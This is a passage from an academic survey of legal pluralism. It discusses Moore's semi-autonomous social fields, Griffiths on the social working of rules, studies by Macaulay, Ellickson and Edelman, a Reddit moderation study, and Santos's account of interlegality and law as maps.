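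Colonial governments had also shaped custom by deciding what to leave alone, so Moore describes "customary law" as a residual category. Custom did not protect everyone equally. In the two land disputes she recounts in that essay, the men trying to acquire more land were a teacher and a mission employee, both salaried. She expected such men generally to do better than their poorer relatives, though their gains might not last because they would divide the land among many children.

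In 1999 two Tanzanian statutes, the Land Act and the Village Land Act, recognised customary law. G. M. Fimbo, a legal scholar whom Moore quotes, wrote that the state "had to cave in on seeing reality". State law and the social field had affected each other.

### Griffiths on the social working of rules

Griffiths tried to build a general theory from such findings. He criticizes what he calls instrumentalism, the practice of treating a statute as a policymaker's tool and asking whether it achieved its purpose. He thinks instrumentalists wrongly assume that the state's commands reach separate individuals undistorted, and that these individuals have no other rules to consider. He proposes starting instead on the "shop floor" of social life, where people deal with one another, and asking what difference a legal rule makes there. He calls this difference the rule's "social working".

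The theory covers only direct effects, meaning behaviour that occurs because of the rule. A rule can directly affect even someone who breaks it, such as a cyclist who rides the wrong way down a one-way street but takes extra care because of the sign. Compliance is not a direct effect if the person would have acted the same way without the rule, as when a patient refuses in writing a treatment that the doctor would not have given anyway. Most Chagga farmers after 1963 were in much the same position as this doctor, since they complied with the new land law by carrying on as before.

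The table lists the kinds of effect Griffiths distinguishes, using as an example an invented rule that a doctor must consult a colleague before a certain procedure.

| Kind of effect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary direct effect | Someone follows the rule in his or her own conduct | A doctor consults a colleague |
| Secondary direct effect | Someone tries to make another person follow it | A nurse reminds a doctor to consult |
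| Special effect | The reminder or sanction works in the case at hand | That doctor consults |
| General effect | It also influences people in other cases | Doctors who hear about it consult without a reminder |
| Indirect effect | Following the rule has further consequences | Doctors make fewer mistakes |

Legislators usually care most about a law's indirect effects, but Griffiths argues that no general theory of these effects is possible. Whether sober driving prevents accidents and whether secure tenure protects farmland are different questions, and each needs its own science. Both effects, however, depend on someone first following the rule. A researcher on Kilimanjaro could therefore ask who changed their conduct because of the land act before asking whether it had reduced exploitation.

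### A field's own rules about state law

Griffiths argues that, besides rules about when to invoke other rules, a field has rules about its relations with other fields, especially the state. Its "sovereignty" rules determine which matters belong to it alone, and its "choice-of-rule" rules determine which rule applies when more than one field has a claim. These rules influence whether people treat a statute as a reason to act and whether anyone may invoke it against a colleague.

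His main example is euthanasia in the Netherlands. The criminal code prohibited it, but from the mid-1980s the courts accepted a defence for doctors who met certain conditions, and an amendment to the code followed in 2002. Legal change had begun when doctors declared publicly that their professional duties came before the prohibition. Many believed that medical ethics, not the state, governed what happened between doctor and patient. Doctors had acted on this conviction during the German occupation, when more than 6,200 of them, over 95% of those in the country, gave up their licences to stop the authorities from taking control of the profession.

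Doctors also had rules about reporting each other. Griffiths notes that in more than 20 years of fairly open euthanasia practice, Dutch medical professionals made almost no complaints to the authorities about one another. This alone is weak evidence of a rule against reporting, because many doctors may have seen nothing to complain about. A Norwegian case gives clearer evidence of a sanction. In 1999 a hospital doctor accused a colleague of performing euthanasia, which was illegal there, and took the accusation to the medical inspectorate and later to prosecutors. Colleagues ostracised the accuser, the hospital temporarily relieved him of his duties, and he apparently never went back. Prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence.

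A field's rules can also help the state. Smoking bans succeeded with hardly any official enforcement. Non-smokers had long been unsure what they could demand of others, and a clear state rule allowed them to ask a smoker to move. In the Ecuadorian Amazon, the government wanted local groups to help enforce its forestry laws, but Griffiths thought the groups were probably too weak to do so even if they wished to. A strong field can therefore obstruct one law and be the best available enforcer of another. The Chagga field, for example, held illegal witchcraft hearings but also made people respect garden boundaries and support poor relatives, as state law required.

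### From a rule on paper to a rule in use

Before people can invoke a rule, they must know the facts, know the rule, see that it covers the facts and decide to act. Griffiths argues that the social field influences each of these steps. At a strictly Calvinist hospital that rejected euthanasia, one specialist performed it for years, and colleagues quietly referred patients to him, though officially nobody knew. When he retired, the staff could not openly discuss how to replace him, because they would have had to admit what they knew.

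People may also know a rule but understand its words differently from the lawyers who wrote it. Doctors at a Dutch hospital described how they had stopped treating a newborn with a fatal condition and then given the baby a heavy dose of a painkiller. The baby died soon after. They called this pain relief and reported a natural death. Under questioning, they said paracetamol would probably have been enough for the pain, and that they had also wanted the baby to die quickly. Griffiths, who attended the discussion, does not think they were lying. They knew Dutch law would probably have excused them if they had described it as ending a life, so they had little to gain from a false label. In his view, "intent" meant something different to them than it does in criminal law.

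A law often works better once somebody has turned it into a local rule. By 1994, three-quarters of Dutch hospitals had a policy that permitted euthanasia under certain conditions, and these policies generally reflected national law. A doctor with only a vague idea of what the law required could comply with it by following the hospital's policy. Similarly, people who fill in a tax form correctly apply rules they may never have read.

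State law also adopts rules from the field. In a 1973 trial of a doctor who had ended a patient's life at the patient's request, the court asked a medical inspector what the profession considered acceptable. It accepted the conditions he listed, which later became the basis for the defence in the courts and for the legislation.

Griffiths believes that such rules often begin in small conflicts. Four doctors in one intensive care unit worked separate shifts, and each could decide to stop treatment that had become futile. One of them stopped treatment so that the patient would die during the next shift. The others objected, and all four agreed that a doctor should, if possible, time the decision so that the patient died during that doctor's own shift. Griffiths saw this as a special case of a rule every child learns, that people should clean up after themselves.

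### What the theory can predict

Griffiths admits that he offers a way of thinking about legislation and few testable propositions. He also anticipates the complaint that he uses the semi-autonomous social field as a "cure-all", and replies that the concept only indicates where to look for explanations. The problem is more serious than this reply suggests, because a researcher can always say that a law succeeded because people in the field supported it, or failed because they didn't. Such an explanation is empty unless the researcher has evidence of their support, or lack of it, that is independent of the outcome.

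He does suggest that a field should have a stronger hold on its members when they meet face to face, are more equal, and depend on each other for vital resources they cannot get elsewhere. The Chagga case fits the conditions of face-to-face contact and dependence well, but not equality, because old men who controlled land and school fees had great power over the young. At least on Kilimanjaro, dependence seems to have mattered more than equality. A proper test would measure how much people in several fields depend on each other before a new statute takes effect, and then predict in which fields they will follow it.

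## Tests in business, ranching, employment and online communities

Other researchers have studied how rules work among Wisconsin manufacturers, Californian ranchers, American employers and the moderators of Reddit's discussion forums. None set out to test Moore's account, so they had no reason to make their evidence fit it, but they also did not always collect the facts a test would need.

### Wisconsin manufacturers and their contracts

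In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), the law professor Stewart Macaulay asked who uses contract law, when and how. Macaulay interviewed 68 business people and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. The interviews ranged from a 30-minute brush-off by a busy sales manager to a six-hour discussion with a large corporation's general counsel. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Seventeen made machinery and none made food, textiles, scientific instruments or petroleum products, so Macaulay warned that sampling bias might be considerable.

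Macaulay used "contract" to mean both careful planning for whatever might go wrong and legal sanctions that one side can use if the other fails to perform. Either can exist without the other. Most larger companies planned their important deals in detail but relied on terms printed on the back of their forms for routine orders. Macaulay also asked some 6,000 manufacturers for copies of their business documents. Of the roughly 1,200 that replied, 850 used standard terms of some kind.

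These terms often failed to produce an agreement. A buyer would send an order form with one set of conditions on the back, and the seller would accept the order on a form with a different set. A clerk with 100 to 500 forms to check each day compared the goods and prices on the front and filed both. Ten of 12 purchasing agents said that the two sets of terms frequently conflicted. A large maker of packaging examined samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that 59.5% to 75% of them, depending on the year, had produced no agreement on terms or no binding contract. The firm was taking a risk, because it could not resell packaging printed with a customer's design.

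Business people also had their own rule about cancelling orders. In contract law, a buyer who cancels owes the seller's expenses so far plus the profit the seller expected. Suppose, with invented figures, that a seller has spent $300 on steel for an order and expected a profit of $150. The buyer legally owes $450, but under the custom Macaulay describes would pay only the $300 for the scrapped steel. All ten purchasing agents he asked expected to be able to cancel on roughly these terms, and all 17 sales staff said they often had to accept cancellations. One lawyer's clients objected to the phrase "breach of contract" because they did not think cancelling was wrong.

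The custom is good evidence for Moore's claim that people in a field make their own rules. It gave buyers a right that contract law denied them, though they still had to cover the seller's main costs.

When a dispute arose, the two sides usually negotiated as if there had never been a contract. Only five of the 12 purchasing agents and two of the 10 sales managers had ever been in a contract dispute in which both sides had lawyers, and none had been through a trial. Macaulay adds that private contract cases made up 2,779 of the 58,293 civil actions in federal district courts in fiscal year 1961, or less than 5%. The court figures are weaker evidence than the interviews because nobody knows the total number of contract disputes.

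Macaulay found many other pressures to perform. Salespeople who had to face a customer angry about a delay pressed the production staff responsible. Some industrial buyers sent each supplier's top managers a "report card" on the company, and the managers could then punish the people at fault. Salesmen and purchasing agents might have known each other for five to 25 years, and the salesmen supplied dinners, Christmas gifts and gossip about competitors. Moore's informant described much the same gifts and favours in the dress trade, so they were probably not peculiar to New York fashion.

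Legal rights still mattered. Macaulay observed that a firm negotiates from a different position if both sides accept that it is claiming a right rather than begging for a favour, even when nobody mentions the law. People also sued once a relationship was over. Perhaps the most common business contract case to reach the appeal courts concerned a manufacturer that had cancelled a dealer's franchise. A car dealer whose franchise was cancelled had no future business to protect, was still paying rent on a showroom, and in many states had some chance of winning. Moore's account would lead us to expect such lawsuits, because people who no longer hope for future orders have no reason to fear losing them.

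The study fits less easily with the idea that a field has one set of rules. Within a single company, sales staff disliked detailed contracts because they got in the way of a sale, while the finance department wanted them to limit risk. The company's practice depended on which department had the power to decide. Power also mattered between companies. Car manufacturers drafted agreements that left their parts suppliers with few or no legal rights against them. In a comment published with Macaulay's article, William Evan argued that the article gave too little weight to such differences in bargaining power. Small suppliers may have done business without enforceable rights more because their customers required it than because it was the custom of the trade.

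### Cattle trespass in Shasta County

Macaulay's business people could ask a company lawyer what their rights were, but the people Robert Ellickson studied in *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986) settled their disputes with little knowledge of the law. Ellickson took his subject from the economist Ronald Coase, who had imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. Coase reasoned that if bargaining cost nothing, the two neighbours would agree on the same number of cattle and the same amount of fencing, whichever of them was legally liable for the damage.

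Shasta County, in northern California, offered a real version of the problem. In most of the county, known as "open range", cattle owners are generally not liable when their animals stray onto unfenced land. Since 1945 the county's elected board has had the power to "close the range" in parts of the county, where owners must then pay for the damage even if they were not careless. In 1973 the board closed 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain. In 1982 it rejected a petition to do the same at nearby Oak Run. Ellickson could therefore compare neighbouring areas under different rules, and look for changes in Round Mountain after its rule changed.

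Ellickson did 73 interviews, most in the summer of 1982. He spoke to 28 landowners: 11 ranchers, four farmers and 13 owners of "ranchettes", small rural plots that seldom earned much from farming. Most of the other interviews were with judges, lawyers, county officials, insurance adjusters and others likely to deal with stray cattle. He checked what people told him against court files and aerial photographs. He did not choose the landowners at random, and he thought they were probably older, wealthier and more active in local affairs than their neighbours. He also suspected a few of retelling events to their own advantage.

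In both open and closed range, nearly everyone believed that owners should keep their animals off other people's land. After an occasional trespass, a good neighbour telephoned the owner, helped to retrieve the animal and put up with any minor damage. A good owner came quickly and apologised. Ranchers sometimes fed a neighbour's stray for months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and almost never asked for payment.

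The same neighbours dealt with one another over water, fences and the volunteer fire department, so they kept a rough mental account of who owed whom across all these dealings. A man Ellickson calls Larry Brennan lost $300 to $500 worth of hay to the cattle of a rancher, Frank Ellis. Ellis offered him hay from his own barn, but Brennan declined, partly because he preferred to have Ellis owe him.

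People began by gossiping about an owner whose cattle strayed repeatedly. If that failed, they might drive the animals somewhere inconvenient or threaten to kill them. Six landowners told Ellickson they had made such threats. He also learned of two people who had shot trespassing cattle, although this is a crime in California. One rancher told a senior law enforcement official that he wanted to castrate a neighbour's troublesome bull. The official answered that he "would have deaf ears", and the rancher said he then castrated the bull.

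In most years, nobody filed a private suit in the county's courts over damage by stray livestock or the cost of feeding it. An adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall one rancher's claim for trespass damage in 20 years. Ellickson found two cases around Oak Run and Round Mountain in which the victim had turned to a lawyer. In one, a ranchette owner called Doug Heinz sued Ellis for $750, and Ellis sued back for $1,500 plus $10,000 in punitive damages. They settled for $300 plus $100 towards Heinz's legal fees, which Ellis's insurer paid. Going to law was itself a breach of these neighbours' rules, and other residents described the people involved in the two disputes as "odd ducks" and "bad apples".

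Few people knew the law well enough to use it. Of 25 landowners, 21 knew whether their land was in open or closed range, but two recent political battles had made them unusually aware of it. Nobody Ellickson met, including the lawyers, had a complete working knowledge of the trespass rules. Two insurance adjusters implied that they would settle a claim without finding out which kind of range it came from. Brennan did not know that he had a strong legal claim against Ellis for his hay. Ellickson concluded that Coase's story had the right outcome for the wrong reason. The legal rule made no difference because it was expensive to learn and enforce, so people ignored it instead of bargaining around it.

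The 1973 closure is a weaker test than it appears, because it made cattle owners liable for damage that most of them already felt obliged to prevent. They could comply by carrying on as before, as most Chagga farmers could after the 1963 land act. The evidence from open range is stronger, because people there followed the neighbours' rule, which favoured the victim, even though the law favoured the cattle owner.

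Shasta County therefore supports Moore's account of how people in a field make and enforce rules, but it fits less well with her account of how state law enters the field. In the dress trade, people bargained with legal rights that they held in reserve. Victims of stray cattle rarely did this, and many could not have, because they misunderstood their rights. The field was close to fully autonomous on cattle trespass but much less so on road accidents. Ranchers could ignore a legal boundary when a cow ate a neighbour's grass, but they fought proposals to close the range because they believed closure would weaken their legal position when a motorist hit one of their cattle. It makes more sense to judge a field's autonomy subject by subject than as a whole.

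Some scholars doubt Ellickson's explanation. In *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, a history of animal trespass in lands that British emigrants settled, Karsten objects that Coase and Ellickson both model people as rational economic actors. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of the book Ellickson developed from the study, notes that the book in places allows law some influence on informal order.

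### Employers' procedures in the courts

Unlike the ranchers, who mostly kept the courts out of their disputes, American employers could not avoid the courts when employees sued for discrimination, but they had a good deal of influence over what the courts accepted as compliance. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination in employment without requiring any particular office or procedure. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), Lauren Edelman examined when 52 organisations changed their personnel practices. She found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s threatened the legitimacy of arbitrary management and so encouraged the spread of due process (fair procedures for decisions about employees) at work.

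In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues then asked how judges treated such procedures. They took a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. For each opinion, they recorded whether the judge mentioned a structure such as a grievance procedure or an anti-harassment policy, treated it as relevant, and deferred to it. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge inferred from the structure that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the structure was adequate.

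In a hypothetical case, a woman says her manager refused her a promotion because of her sex, and the company replies that it scores every candidate on a standard form. The judge can examine the procedure by asking how the manager arrived at the scores, or defer to it by accepting the form as a sign of fairness.

Deference became more common over the 35 years. Judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little clout and when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intent. They deferred more often in cases about intent than in cases about a hostile working environment, even though in 1998 the Supreme Court had made grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies relevant to hostile working environment cases.

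Edelman calls the process behind these results "legal endogeneity" because the organisations a law regulates help to determine its meaning. When a statute is vague, employers respond with offices and procedures that signal attention to the law, and other employers copy them. Lawyers assure their clients that these structures offer protection, and later make the same argument to judges. Many federal judges had held senior posts in organisations or represented large ones as lawyers, so the argument would have been familiar to them.

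*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to study who won. Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred. The effect was especially strong among liberal judges, who were otherwise more favourable to employees, so general sympathy for employers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These results do not prove that deference decided the cases, because a judge who already believes the employer may cite its procedures to justify the decision. The sample also excludes every dispute that ended without a judicial opinion, and it stops in 1999. However, there is separate evidence that an employer's procedures are a poor guide to its conduct. Krieger and colleagues cite research on companies that set up equal-opportunity offices without giving them real authority to change how managers behaved.

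American employers, like the Chagga sellers of huts, reinterpreted a law in a way they could accept, but in the American case federal judges adopted the reinterpretation and applied it to other people's disputes. These judges seem to have adopted the field's standards with little inquiry, whereas the Dutch court asked a medical inspector about euthanasia. It therefore matters who within a field makes its rules. Managers and their advisers shaped the procedures, and the employees who lost in court probably had little say in them.

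### Comments that Reddit moderators remove

Macaulay and Ellickson learned about sanctions mostly from what people told them. On Reddit, researchers can directly observe one sanction, the removal of comments. Volunteer moderators run each forum, or "subreddit", and remove comments they consider unacceptable, while the company that owns the site sets rules for all forums. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan and colleagues analysed 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 leading subreddits removed over ten months.

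The researchers trained a separate program for each subreddit to predict whether its moderators would remove a given comment. They then ran removed comments through the other subreddits' programs. If nearly all the programs predicted that a comment would be removed, it probably broke what they call a "macro" norm, one common to most of Reddit. They also identified "meso" norms, which certain groups of subreddits share, and "micro" norms, which belong to a single subreddit. They read samples of the comments to work out what the norms were. Racist and homophobic abuse, for example, broke a macro norm.

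The study resembles Pospisil's work among the Kapauku, since both look for rules in decisions that people enforced. It supports Moore's view that small settings develop their own rules inside larger ones. Meso norms also fit her description of fields as overlapping chains, because the subreddits that share a norm need not have a common organisation. The study's records can also help teach norms to AI systems.

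The main limitation is that a removal does not show why the moderator made it. Moderators may delete racist abuse because the company requires it, because their own members object, or because they bring the standards of the wider society with them. Comparing subreddits cannot separate these explanations, so a norm shared by all the subreddits need not come from the site's owner. This seriously weakens the study as a test of Moore's account. The data also omit comments that moderators missed and milder sanctions, such as ridicule or downvotes from other users. In a small forum where people know each other, those milder sanctions may enforce most of the norms.

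### When outside rules changed conduct

Civil rights law changed how American employers organised themselves and, in some companies, who became a manager. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, part of the US Department of Labor, oversaw federal contractors. Some of them signed compliance agreements with it that set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), as summarised by Krieger and colleagues, found that these agreements increased the numbers of female and minority managers. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes for minorities did little to improve the position of either group, and may have harmed minorities.

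Employers adopted all of these measures in response to civil rights law, so the workplace does not simply resist legislation. The difference seems to lie in what the employer had to do. A general ban on discrimination left employers to work out how to comply, and a company could point to a training course whether or not it changed anything. An agreement set a target, and an outside agency could check it by counting people and hold the company to account for missing it. In Moore's terms, the agreement changed what somebody could require of the employer. The evidence has limits, since a company can promote more women and still treat many employees unfairly. Companies that signed agreements may also have differed from the rest, for instance because they had more room to improve.

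In a smaller example from Shasta County, the threat of a new legal rule was enough to make a rancher build a fence. Frank Ellis cared little what his neighbours thought of him. They reported him to the county Cattlemen's Association, hoping he would at least value the respect of other ranchers, but that failed too. The association's president explained that Ellis, who had lived in the county for about a decade, had not been there "all that long". Then John Caton, the area's elected supervisor, told Ellis that he would support closing the range at Oak Run unless Ellis built three miles of fence along the road. Ellis had the fence built. About six months later, under growing pressure from creditors, he moved away and ordered his workers to destroy it.

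An earlier supervisor, Norman Wagoner, had used the same threat to draw on the field's own sanctions. When residents complained about stray cattle, he would call the local ranchers together and advise them to put pressure on the offender or risk a closure that would affect them all. Closing the range gave victims a right to damages, but they had to sue to enforce it, and most thought it wrong to sue a neighbour. The threat of closure worked without a lawsuit because it gave ranchers a reason to use gossip and disapproval, which they already considered legitimate.

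Ellis's fence lasted only as long as he had to live with the people who wanted it. The employment agreements now face a similar test, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1965 presidential order on which the system of goals and timetables rested. If companies that had signed agreements keep promoting women and minorities at the same rate, this will suggest that they had adopted the goals as their own rules. A sharp fall would suggest that the goals had depended on the agency's pressure.

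## How legal orders overlap and mix in Santos's account of interlegality

Frank Ellis built his fence because a county supervisor threatened him, but he also had to deal with his neighbours, other ranchers and his creditors. A researcher following Moore would identify these people and find out what each could do to him, but that would not reveal how Ellis saw the trouble. He may have thought of a stray cow as a debt to a neighbour, a matter for his insurer or a political nuisance, and perhaps as all three in the same afternoon.

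In *Rätten*, the Swedish version of an annual lecture for the *Journal of Law and Society*, Santos (1987) complained that sociologists had treated law and society as two separate things and asked only whether they matched, comparing a statute with what people did and reporting the gap. He wanted to know how a legal order represents social life, including how much detail it takes in, what it treats as central and what language it uses. He looked for the answer in the work of cartographers.

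### Why laws distort reality, as maps do

Santos retells a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a ruler who ordered an exact map of his realm. The cartographers made one, but it was as big as the realm and nobody could use it. A map has to leave things out to be useful. A host's sketch of the way to his house can get nearly everything wrong except the turnings and still get a guest there. Medieval charts of harbours and coasts represented the globe poorly but served sailors very well. Such distortions need not mislead anyone who knows how the mapmaker produced them.

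Santos argues that laws are maps. Written laws resemble printed maps, and unwritten customs resemble the mental maps that people carry of their surroundings. In his example, officials applying a labour statute have to act as if nothing else regulated the workplace, so they disregard the factory's own rules and the customs of production, and they treat earlier labour statutes as gone. This misdescribes the workplace, because the other rules still operate and the repealed statutes survive in people's memories and in the way they have arranged their work.

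Griffiths had similarly complained about lawyers who mistake the state's claim to regulate everything for a fact. Santos extends the complaint to every normative order, because he thinks each one aims at a monopoly over the conduct it covers. That seems too strong, because some customs would make no sense without another order's rules. The union agent's favours in the New York dress trade, for example, depended on the union contract.

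Santos argues that laws, like maps, distort reality through scale, projection and symbolisation. A mapmaker chooses each separately, but each choice limits the options for the other two.

### Scale and the factory dispute

A map's scale is the ratio between a distance on the map and the same distance on the ground. At 1:10,000, a street 100 metres long takes up a centimetre. At 1:1,000,000, it takes up a tenth of a millimetre and disappears. A "large-scale" map therefore covers a small area in detail, while a "small-scale" map covers a large area with little detail. Scale also affects what a map can show, so geographers need a small scale for climate and a large one for erosion.

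Santos classifies local law as large-scale, state law as medium-scale and international law as small-scale. By international law he mainly means the rules that multinational companies, banks and their associations create for each other through contracts and standard practices. He then imagines a labour dispute in a Portuguese factory that makes a part for a multinational company. All three kinds of law apply to it:

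| Legal order | What the dispute amounts to | What it is connected with |
|---|---|---|
| Factory code | The main thing the code exists to prevent, contain and settle | Discipline and the details of daily work |
| National labour law | One episode, though an important one, in industrial relations | Political stability, inflation, incomes policy and the relative power of unions, business and government |
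| International contracting | A minor detail, hardly worth mentioning | Economic relations between companies in different countries |

Suppose the dispute began when a foreman docked a machinist's pay for coming back late from a break (an invented detail). Under the factory code, it matters when the bell rang and whether the foreman had excused other late workers. A labour inspector would care more about whether the deduction was lawful and whether the workers gave notice before they stopped work. The multinational might record the dispute only as a late delivery.

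The three orders regulate the same event, but Santos thinks they deal with different problems and that the illusion of a single problem has practical consequences. The workers, and sometimes their employer, tend to see the dispute in all its detail. Union leaders tend to see a crisis in a relationship that has to continue, and look for a compromise between the factory's view and national law's. For the multinational, the dispute is a small problem that it can avoid by moving production to Taiwan or Malaysia. Workers and union leaders could therefore disagree about a settlement even though they are on the same side.

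In the doctoral dissertation *Legal borderlines*, Llorca (2024) objects to tying each scale to one kind of law. National legislation can regulate the smallest details, and a local order may consist of a general story that people adapt to each case. International sports law applies worldwide and can still have very local effects. Llorca suggests treating scale as a choice available to any legal order. The objection looks right, so the scale of a rule should be established case by case. Evidence from Shasta County supports this. The neighbours' basic rule about stray cattle was very general, whereas the county drew exact boundaries between open and closed range.

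Santos's better evidence that scale matters comes from his research in Cape Verde in 1984 and 1985. After independence from Portugal in 1975, the new state set up popular courts, in which lay judges from the community heard minor criminal and civil cases. The government wanted these courts to absorb as much local custom as possible. The written laws governing the courts were few and vague. Judges often did not know these laws or ignored them, and the Ministry of Justice was not much concerned about this.

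However, the state and the ruling party took great care over who became a judge. They preferred young or middle-aged men whom they considered politically reliable, while many villagers associated justice with wise old men. Officials and villagers could agree on the content of a custom and still disagree about who should apply it. Santos explains this friction by a difference in scale. Villagers saw custom as the local law, well suited to settling quarrels between neighbours, while the state saw it as part of a larger project to consolidate the country, unify its law and educate its citizens politically.

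Scale also affects what people can do with a law. In a Rio de Janeiro squatter settlement that Santos studied in 1970, the residents' informal law closely reflected their circumstances, settled disputes between them and helped them stay where they were. Ten years later, he studied squatters in Recife, in north-eastern Brazil, who wanted secure access to land. They turned to state law, which represented their lives crudely but clearly showed their position in relation to the landowners and the government, and the shortest route to security.

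Santos generalises that where the two kinds of law meet, large-scale law tends to become defensive and to govern routine matters, while people use small-scale law more aggressively and in crises. Recife fits this pattern, but a simpler explanation is that a state court could stop a landowner from evicting people, which a residents' association could not do. Squatters would therefore have had reason to go to court regardless of how detailed state law was.

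### Three thresholds and a murder trial

Every legal order also has a threshold below which it does not regulate. Santos divides this threshold into three:

- The detection threshold separates the details that count from those that do not.
- The discrimination threshold is the smallest difference between two acts that justifies treating them differently.
- The evaluation threshold is the smallest difference in ethical quality that makes one act lawful and another unlawful.

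Santos illustrates them with a trial from Portugal's revolutionary crisis of 1974 and 1975, which followed the fall of a dictatorship that had lasted almost fifty years. A farm worker was accused of murdering a landowner. In his defence, he said that the landowner had provoked him and had treated farm workers arbitrarily and violently throughout António Salazar's rule.

Under ordinary state law, then called "democratic legality", the killing and the landowner's conduct were very different, both structurally and ethically. Under the competing "revolutionary legality", they were alike in one important respect because both were illegal. The killing did not count as a revolutionary act, but people could understand it as a response to the landowner's despotic behaviour, and on that basis the worker could go free.

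The thresholds help to locate the disagreement. The two sides had no need to dispute who had killed whom, but they differed over whether years of abuse belonged in the case, which is a question of detection, and whether that abuse had been unlawful, which is a question of evaluation. The discrimination threshold is harder to apply. Santos says it was lower under revolutionary legality, which by his own definition should make it easier to treat two acts differently, yet in this case it treated them as similar. The thresholds also do not explain why so many people found revolutionary legality convincing in 1974, when the fall of the dictatorship had only just made it possible to accuse a landowner of wrongdoing.

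When a government deregulates, it raises the threshold of state law, so fewer details and distinctions matter to officials. Santos points out that regulation under another order may then increase. Something like this may have happened within Chagga families when local magistrates lost their power over land disputes. Counting statutes alone would not reveal such an increase.

### Projection: what a legal order puts at the centre

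Mapmakers cannot flatten a globe without distorting it, and a projection is a method of distributing the distortion. Some projections preserve areas and distort angles, while others do the opposite. Santos recalls that during the Cold War, Western media showed the Soviet Union on Mercator's projection, which enlarges regions far from the equator, making the country look more menacing. Maps also have a centre, which medieval European mapmakers often placed at Jerusalem and Arab mapmakers at Mecca.

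In law, projection means the way an order draws its boundaries and arranges what lies inside them. Santos argues that each order has a basic fact or metaphor at its centre, which in the law of modern capitalist states is the private contract. Courts, scholars and officials have put most of their effort into contracts and have carried contractual ideas into constitutional, administrative and even criminal law.

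Land and housing were at the centre of the legal order in the Rio settlement that Santos, in *The Law of the Oppressed*, called by the fictitious name Pasargada. He regarded housing conditions as an especially clear case of class domination. The residents' association acted as an informal court. When it dealt with a crime, a disturbance or a family matter, it always looked for a connection with land or housing, and then used the skills it had acquired in property disputes. In an invented example, it might have treated a couple's separation mainly as a question of who would keep the house.

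Santos expects distortion to be greatest far from the centre of a legal order, because people there must use concepts developed for something else. He also expects different orders to overlap most at their edges. Both ideas give researchers reason to look for mixed rules in matters that a legal order covers only marginally. They are less useful than they could be because Santos offers no way to identify an order's centre without first locating the distortions.

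Santos also uses projection to contrast law that follows a person with law that covers a territory. In ancient Rome, citizens had their own civil law, and a different body of law developed for everyone else. Modern states mostly apply one law to everybody within their borders. Santos thinks that multinational companies have revived the older pattern, because they take their standard contracts and codes of conduct with them wherever they operate. As a sign of how often they violate national law, he cites a proposed code of ethics that told them to respect the laws of the countries where they do business. This is thin evidence, since codes of ethics often repeat obvious duties.

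### Symbolisation and the judge who changed her style

Some signs on a map look like what they represent, such as a cluster of little trees for a forest, and others are conventions, such as a circle for a town. Santos finds a similar contrast between two styles of law. He calls them Homeric and biblical, after the literary scholar Erich Auerbach's contrast between the storytelling of Homer's *Odyssey* and that of the Bible. The names have nothing to do with religion here.

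In the "Homeric" style, people cut the flow of everyday life into separate events, such as contracts and lawsuits, describe them in abstract and formal terms, and sharply separate law from fact. In the "biblical" style, they leave an event in its surroundings, describe it in informal, figurative and emotional language, and do little to separate law from fact. Modern state law is mostly Homeric, but Santos thinks that every period has some of both.

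In the Cape Verdean popular courts, the older judges usually spoke and gestured in the biblical style. Younger ones often tried to behave like professional judges, or even party officials, and adopted the Homeric style. Santos describes one judge who used both, Nha Bia, who sat on the court of Lem Cachorro, on the outskirts of the capital, Praia. She often heard disputes between women about who came first in the queue for the day's water. These quarrels had long been very common, and she felt free to deal with them "in her own way", which was the biblical one. She tended to switch to the more formal Homeric style when a dispute was unusual, had political overtones or involved powerful people, that is, when somebody might question her competence or her right to decide.

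Her case is valuable because the same judge uses different styles, so her age, training and character cannot explain the difference. It probably comes from her position. In a water dispute, everyone accepted her authority, so she could be informal. Against a powerful neighbour, she needed the state's authority as well as her own, and she could claim it by speaking like an official judge. Similarly, Klijn began with a polite reminder on the train and mentioned the conductor only when he had to.

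Sometimes people have to translate between the styles. In Recife, leaders of the settlements and lawyers hired by the Catholic Church explained the squatters' claims one way to the residents and another way to state courts and housing officials. At other times both styles appeared together at land trials, where large groups of squatters shouted slogans or sang hymns while the court dealt with the case in its own formal language.

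### Interlegality as the experience of legal pluralism

Santos uses the term interlegality for the way several legal spaces overlap and mix in people's minds as much as in their actions. It affects both major crises and dull routine in people's lives. His account differs from the earlier view among anthropologists, who had usually pictured plural legal orders as separate bodies of rules that existed side by side in one territory.

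Santos describes interlegality as the "phenomenological" counterpart of legal pluralism. Phenomenology studies experience from the point of view of the person who has it. An observer can describe the legal pluralism of a settlement in Recife by listing the orders in force there. A resident deciding whether to pay rent, sign a petition or ask the association for help, however, has one situation to deal with. Her sense of what she may do comes from several orders, probably without her knowing which part came from which. If so, counting the orders may be impossible, as critics of the idea have objected.

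The mixture is also uneven and unstable, because the orders arose at different times and change at different speeds. A repealed statute may influence what people expect from an employer long after lawyers have stopped citing it.

Moore came close to Santos's idea of interlegality when she refused to treat the Chagga man's "adoption" of a widow's daughters as a clash between two legal systems. But the man seems to have kept the two orders carefully apart in his mind, since he planned to profit from the difference between them. People can therefore mix legal orders in what they do without mixing them in how they think. Santos's evidence is also mostly about conduct, such as how judges spoke and where squatters took their claims. It is plausible to infer from this that people mix legal orders in their minds too, but that inference needs evidence about how they reason.

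Santos also suggests why most people would not describe their lives in this way. Schools, courts and the media have taught them to recognise law by the scale and language of the state. Neighbourhood rules seem too close to everyday life to be law, and the rules of international business seem too remote. He compares this to the way a literary canon settles what counts as literature. This would help explain why Shasta County ranchers could follow their neighbours' rules for decades without thinking of them as law.

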